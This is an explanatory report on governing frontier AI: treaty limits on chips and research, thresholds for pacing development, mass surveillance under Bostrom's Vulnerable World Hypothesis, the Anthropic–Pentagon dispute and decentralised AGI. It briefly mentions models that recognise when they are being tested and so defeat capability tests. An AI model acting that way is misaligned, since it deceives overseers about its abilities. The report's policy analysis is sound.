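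Making the research illegal would probably discourage most people from doing it. Scher guesses that the total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls this speculative. The ban could make the treaty last much longer even if some research continued. If progress slowed to a tenth of its speed, the limit of 16 chips would take about 25 years to fall to one, instead of two and a half.

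That estimate depends on people doing most of the research. Secret work now requires both rare experts and chips, but once AI systems can do it alone, chips will be enough. AI systems are also easy to copy, and much harder than people to interview about their former colleagues. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem, and he remains uncertain how easy it would be to verify the restrictions. AI companies already use their models for a growing share of their research, so this part of the treaty would be harder to enforce now than when Scher and colleagues drafted it.

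### Slowing down without stopping

People at the leading AI companies have made less drastic proposals to pace development at the frontier. These include a July 2026 letter from laboratory staff and a 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier". A company that slowed down alone would mainly help its competitors. For pacing to last, each company would need evidence that the others had slowed down too, including on models they had not released.

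In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Others would therefore have to verify the ability of the developer's best model and the quality of its safeguards. Verifying the safeguards may be harder, because passing a test shows only that they withstood the methods the testers tried.

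The yardstick that OpenAI suggested, as Mowshowitz recounts, is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity is an attractive measure because software can calculate it for any text without a human judge. To trust the result, other companies would have to know that the developer had submitted its best model and had not seen the test text beforehand. They would also need a common unit, because models divide text into tokens differently.

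In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, objects that perplexity is easy to manipulate and misses much of what makes a model capable. To illustrate, suppose two models predict text equally well, and reinforcement learning then raises one model's score on a programming test from 50 to 80 per cent without improving its predictions. A limit on perplexity would still apply equally to both models. Kaplan also expects that such a limit would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning.

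Every yardstick that developers might use requires different evidence.

| Limit on | What others would have to verify | What the limit can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How many operations all the developer's chips spent on the model | Better algorithms |
| Perplexity | The best model's predictions on unseen text | Skills from later training |
| Scores on capability tests | The best model's results when it tries its hardest | Abilities that nobody tested |

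Capability tests come closest to measuring what the limits are meant to control. Developers normally want their models to score as high as possible, but under a limit, a low score would let them continue development. Scher warns that researchers don't yet have reliable tests for models that recognise when they are being tested. Developers could combine several measures and stop at whichever limit a model reached first. That would catch more kinds of progress, but outsiders would need all the evidence in the table to check compliance.

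### Whether centralisation is worth its price

Central limits reduce the number of actors that can cause a catastrophe. If each actor has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of committing a violation that nobody stops, reducing the number of actors from 100 to ten cuts the total yearly risk from 9.5 to 1 per cent. But the central body can also make disastrous mistakes, such as approving a dangerous training run. If it had a 5 per cent chance of doing so each year, the total risk would be about 6 per cent, still an improvement. If it had a 10 per cent chance, the total would be 11 per cent, more than the 9.5 per cent without limits.

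A central body can also act faster than a large group of governments, and the draft treaty sets deadlines in hours and days. But its speed depends on how many members have a veto. Adding members would make the Council more representative but less able to act. If each member had a veto and independently supported a measure with 90 per cent probability, a council of two would pass it 81 per cent of the time and a council of five only 59 per cent.

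Much of this advantage disappears if important countries stay out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Under the treaty, members could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, while outsiders would normally get none. This gives most countries a strong incentive to join, but the incentive is weak for a country that makes its own chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency.

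A government could also join the treaty and secretly break it. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that South Africa developed nuclear weapons undetected, and AI research needs fewer distinctive materials. A halt would make a secret project more rewarding, since a country could take the lead even with slow progress if everyone else had stopped. But governments that trusted the inspections would have less reason to fear falling behind, which is one of the main motives for starting such a project. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to choose between tolerating the risk of a rival's secret project and abandoning the treaty.

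The longer a halt lasts, the longer people do without the medicines, discoveries and services that better general models could have provided. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify this. Someone who considers extinction far less likely, or who expects more capable AI to help solve the safety problem, could reasonably disagree, and better inspections would not settle that disagreement. On the second point, Scher and colleagues reply that early systems of this kind may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and that nobody could be confident they were trustworthy.

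Central limits also make the whole world dependent on one body's judgement, even if it never abuses its power. If the Council sets a threshold too high, every country faces the danger, and if it sets one too low, every country loses the benefits. Separate regulators would make different mistakes and could learn from one another. But when one careless project could harm everybody, the most lenient regulator determines much of the risk. This is the best argument for a common limit, but it doesn't justify letting two governments set that limit alone. The draft treaty would invite all members to a review conference every three years, but only the Council would decide whether to change anything.

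## Surveillance, concentrated power and the risk of abuse

In case C, where an individual already has a dangerous model at home, preventing a catastrophe would probably require watching what people do in private. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known argument that this may one day be necessary. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful to some degree). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

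### Why prevention might require surveillance

Bostrom's argument has five steps:

1. If technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world's political order changes.
2. In the present order, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake.
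3. Human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
4. Punishment does not deter such people, and restrictions on research, materials or information work against only some technologies.
5. General protection would therefore take far more effective preventive policing and much stronger global governance.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

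An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a history in which people could make one from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a bomb whatever the punishment, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide.

Persuading half of the would-be attackers to change their minds would reduce the risk only slightly. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation, and Bostrom treats each power of ten in that range as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by 0.3 of a power of ten, which over a range of four powers of ten removes about 7.5 per cent of the risk. This is in line with his estimate of 5 to 10 per cent.

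Policing alone would not be enough. A government in full control of its citizens might still start a war or join a reckless race, and Bostrom gives the race to build superintelligence as a possible example. Another government might refuse to monitor its citizens because it values their privacy, and attackers could then work from its territory. The argument therefore also requires global governance, though it need not be democratic. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower able to impose its will on everyone else would be sufficient.

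### A camera around every neck

Bostrom describes a possible extreme version of this policing, the "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, a name he chose for its Orwellian sound. AI systems would classify the wearer's movements and nearby objects using the tag's cameras and microphones. If something looked suspicious, a "freedom officer" would watch the feed and could question the wearer or send police or a drone. Software would blur intimate body parts, and both AI and people would supervise the officers. The tags would also capture everything on a wearer's screen, so encryption would not hide what somebody did with a downloaded model.

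Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He doesn't claim the price is already that low, but he thinks that if it were, the savings from reduced crime would plausibly exceed the cost.

False alarms would be affordable as well. If the AI wrongly flagged each person once a year, officers would have to review about 22 million false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, this would take about 460,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. The loss of privacy would be a much bigger problem, since a stranger would watch a live feed of the average innocent person once a year.

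Bostrom does not recommend building this system. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that the hypothesis provides a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. This reason becomes stronger as the hypothesis becomes more probable. He explicitly leaves open whether other reasons outweigh it, and suggests that it might be prudent to begin with narrower measures, such as tracking key biological materials and checking the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories.

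Bostrom worries about waiting too long to build a surveillance system. A dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, while a reliable system would take years to build. States could build one in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he concedes this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government would only have to switch on.

### Objections and replies

Few people want mass destruction, and those who do may lack the skill to cause it. Bostrom replies that even a few such people are dangerous once a single attack is enough to devastate civilisation, and he notes that both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear and biological weapons. Neither group devastated civilisation, so intent alone is not sufficient. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much easier technology will make mass destruction.

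Surveillance might also create more attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarian repression radicalises a significant share of the people who would destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. The example is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. On Bostrom's assumptions, doubling the number of potential attackers would raise the risk only by about as much as halving the number would lower it. In addition to Bostrom's proposals, Ćirković wants governments to limit totalitarianism and researchers to map possible technologies so that they can recognise the dangerous ones before anyone invents them.

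Another objection is that defences may keep up, for example through better vaccines or protective equipment. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability ends once society can afford to prevent unacceptable damage, so this objection makes the first step of his argument less likely to be true without refuting the argument. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen describes an opposite "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely even without stronger controls. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum and points out that the danger of a technology depends on what else a society has. For example, fire is much easier to deal with where there are firefighters and fire-retardant materials.

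This favours strengthening defences while there is time, as Toner proposes. But an attacker may need to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Nobody can test either hypothesis by experiment, because both are about technologies that don't exist yet.

The most serious objection is that those who run the surveillance could become more dangerous than the people they monitor. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He replies that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a harsher one from being built in a panic, and that some extra risk of tyranny could be worth accepting.

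Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 0.5 per cent a year and surveillance cuts it to 0.1 per cent. This reduces the risk over 50 years from 22 to 5 per cent. But if a despot has a 1 per cent chance each year of taking over the system, the chance of a takeover within 50 years is 39 per cent. With these invented figures, surveillance is worthwhile only if tyranny is much less bad than the catastrophe, or if people can overthrow the despot, which would be difficult if the despot could watch every opposition meeting.

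### How each design could be abused

A central agency could turn its system against political opponents with few changes. Software that looks for people building weapons can look for people organising a strike once somebody rewrites its instructions. A secret police force needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or warn the targets. An automated system needs far fewer people, so it removes this check on abuse.

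The issuer of chip licences could apply political pressure without openly refusing anyone. It might renew its allies' licences immediately and delay an opponent's for "technical checks". If each licence lasts 30 days, the opponent would face this risk every month, and outsiders would struggle to tell a deliberate delay from a fault. The threat of delay could influence a trade negotiation even if the issuer never carried it out.

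An AI company that searches conversations for dangerous requests has to process everyone's conversations, including those about illnesses, legal troubles and political opinions. An employee could read a former partner's conversations, managers could search for whoever is talking to a journalist, or a government could demand the results. Even if none of this happens, users may become more guarded. Bostrom expects people who feel that everything is on the record to say and do fewer unconventional things.

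Spreading the monitoring among many watchers doesn't necessarily make it less intrusive. Suppose ten services each record a random 20 per cent of a person's activities. If they pool their data, they see about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A government that can demand data from all ten would learn nearly as much as a central agency would.

Pooling decisions also multiplies mistakes. If each of ten services wrongly bans 0.1 per cent of its users, and all ten enforce each other's bans, about 1 per cent of innocent users lose access to all of them. Those users may then have to appeal to ten companies, whereas one court order could correct a central agency. Having more watchers also gives thieves more places to steal data from. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper on reducing such risks without centralised solutions, treats trustworthy cybersecurity as a prerequisite for its proposals. Distributed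 monitoring protects people only if the watchers are secure and can refuse to share what they know.

### What protections cost in detection

Bostrom suggests limiting abuse through "structured transparency". The system would need permission from several independent parties to operate, and each official would receive only the information needed for a legitimate decision. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is both highly effective and somewhat resistant to misuse, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

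Nielsen is more hopeful. Most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight and rarely split their work among actors with different motives, so adding these protections could prevent many of the worst abuses. He calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning surveillance with very strong guarantees, including mathematical proofs where possible. Neither he nor Bostrom estimates how many violations monitors would miss because of these protections.

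| Protection | How it limits abuse | What monitors could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow questions | The operator can't search for whatever it likes | Violations that nobody foresaw |
| Results without raw data | Staff don't see private conversations | Context that would show whether an alarm is correct |
| Split authority | No single body can start a search | Cases in which another body refuses or delays |
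| Public logs | Outsiders can notice political or excessive searches | Suspects who learn about the search from the log |
| Appeal | Innocent people can get a decision reversed | Violations that continue during the appeal |
| Expiry dates | Old records and emergency powers lapse | Plans that take longer than the records last |

Narrow questions miss violations that the rule-makers did not anticipate. If the questions cover 80 per cent of violations and the monitor detects 90 per cent of those, it detects 72 per cent overall. Withholding the raw data, as in the privacy-preserving checks between rival states, can also make it harder to clear an innocent person. One remedy is to let the accused release their own data.

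Splitting authority need not block many justified searches if the bodies are independent. Suppose three judges each approve 90 per cent of justified searches and 10 per cent of abusive ones.

| Approval needed from | Justified searches approved | Abusive searches approved |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 10% |
| Two of three judges | 97% | 2.8% |
| All three judges | 73% | 0.1% |

Requiring approval from two of the three judges prevents more abuse and blocks fewer justified searches than relying on a single judge. Requiring all three prevents almost all abuse but blocks more than a quarter of justified searches. Under either rule, the advantage largely disappears if one government appoints all the judges and expects loyalty. Multi-party signatures on chip licences have the same problem.

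If violators can carry on during an appeal, they may finish before it is decided. Ten thousand H100s, for example, could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 30 days. An authority could pause the run first and hear the appeal quickly, but an innocent company would then lose computing time. Publishing logs six months late avoids warning suspects, but can also hide an abuse for six months. If monitors delete records after 30 days, they can't connect a purchase in January with another in April, unless they are allowed to keep the records of people already under investigation.

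These protections are much easier to provide when the rule covers large data centres, as in case A, because inspectors can count computing operations without learning anything about private individuals. In case C, the evidence is what people do in private, so every restriction on what monitors may see also gives offenders a way to avoid detection.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who sets the limits

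Protections also need someone who can refuse an improper request. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disputed whether an AI company should have that power. Claude was already used extensively for national security work. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

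The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Amodei accepts that the military makes military decisions and supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. But he argues that in a narrow set of cases AI can undermine democratic values instead of defending them.

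Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to DW. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggests that the two sides could still disagree about definitions. For example, one side might count only the interception of private messages as surveillance, while the other might include AI analysis of records the government had obtained lawfully. Anthropic said the Pentagon had proposed contract wording that would let it disregard the safeguards "at will".

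After the talks failed, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the government to stop its contractors from using Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains how the courts split. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version after deployment.

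Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave a more practical reason in November. He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, and that the Pentagon's suppliers need AI for that work (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). These restrictions are broader than the two exceptions in Amodei's statement, so the two sides describe the disagreement differently.

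Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on 18 November to decline, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

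The government reasonably objects to letting an unelected company decide how a democracy may defend itself. But if a company can lose its government business and its customers among contractors for refusing a request, other companies will be less willing to refuse. Refusal alone is also weak protection, because the government can turn to a competitor or run an open-weight model. Both court cases were about the designations, so neither settled where lawful analysis ends and mass surveillance begins. Congress could draw that line in a law that applied to every supplier and agency.

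### The case for decentralised development

Some researchers want to avoid concentrated power by decentralising the AI itself. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Ben Goertzel argues for decentralising artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He is defending his own design, a network called Hyperon that he is building with colleagues at SingularityNET, a decentralised AI project.

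Goertzel expects AGI to run on ordinary computers in many places, so governments could not control it by controlling a few giant data centres. If he is right, the realistic choice is between different kinds of decentralised AI. He prefers a network whose reasoning people can inspect and whose many participants govern it together. He argues that a company ultimately serves its shareholders and a state serves its own power, while a shared network would reflect a wider range of interests. His argument is much weaker if the best AI continues to need enormous data centres, as it does now.

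Goertzel admits that wealthy participants could capture the network's governance and that a determined state might rebuild the network's abilities elsewhere. He also admits that a system perhaps a tenth as intelligent as the whole network might be enough to help terrorists make a biological weapon. He looks most closely at the risk that someone could copy part of the network, "fine-tune out the beneficial goals" and put in harmful ones.

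As a remedy, Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* proposes storing the most valuable part of the system, which chooses each next step of reasoning, only as encrypted pieces on many computers. The computers would work out each step together, using a cryptographic method that reveals the chosen step but not the pieces. A thief who broke into one computer would not find a complete copy of this part. Encryption takes a lot of computing power, so most of the reasoning would still run unencrypted.

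Goertzel is still working out the mathematics and lists several ways the scheme could fail. An attacker could train an imitation by observing the network's answers for long enough, or create enough false identities to gain control of a group authorised to use it. A legitimately authorised group could still ask for something harmful. A young network would not be fully protected until it had built up the shared experience that makes it hard to copy. To limit these dangers, the network would have to check identities, screen requests and watch for unusual behaviour, so decentralised development would need much of the monitoring that a company's service does.
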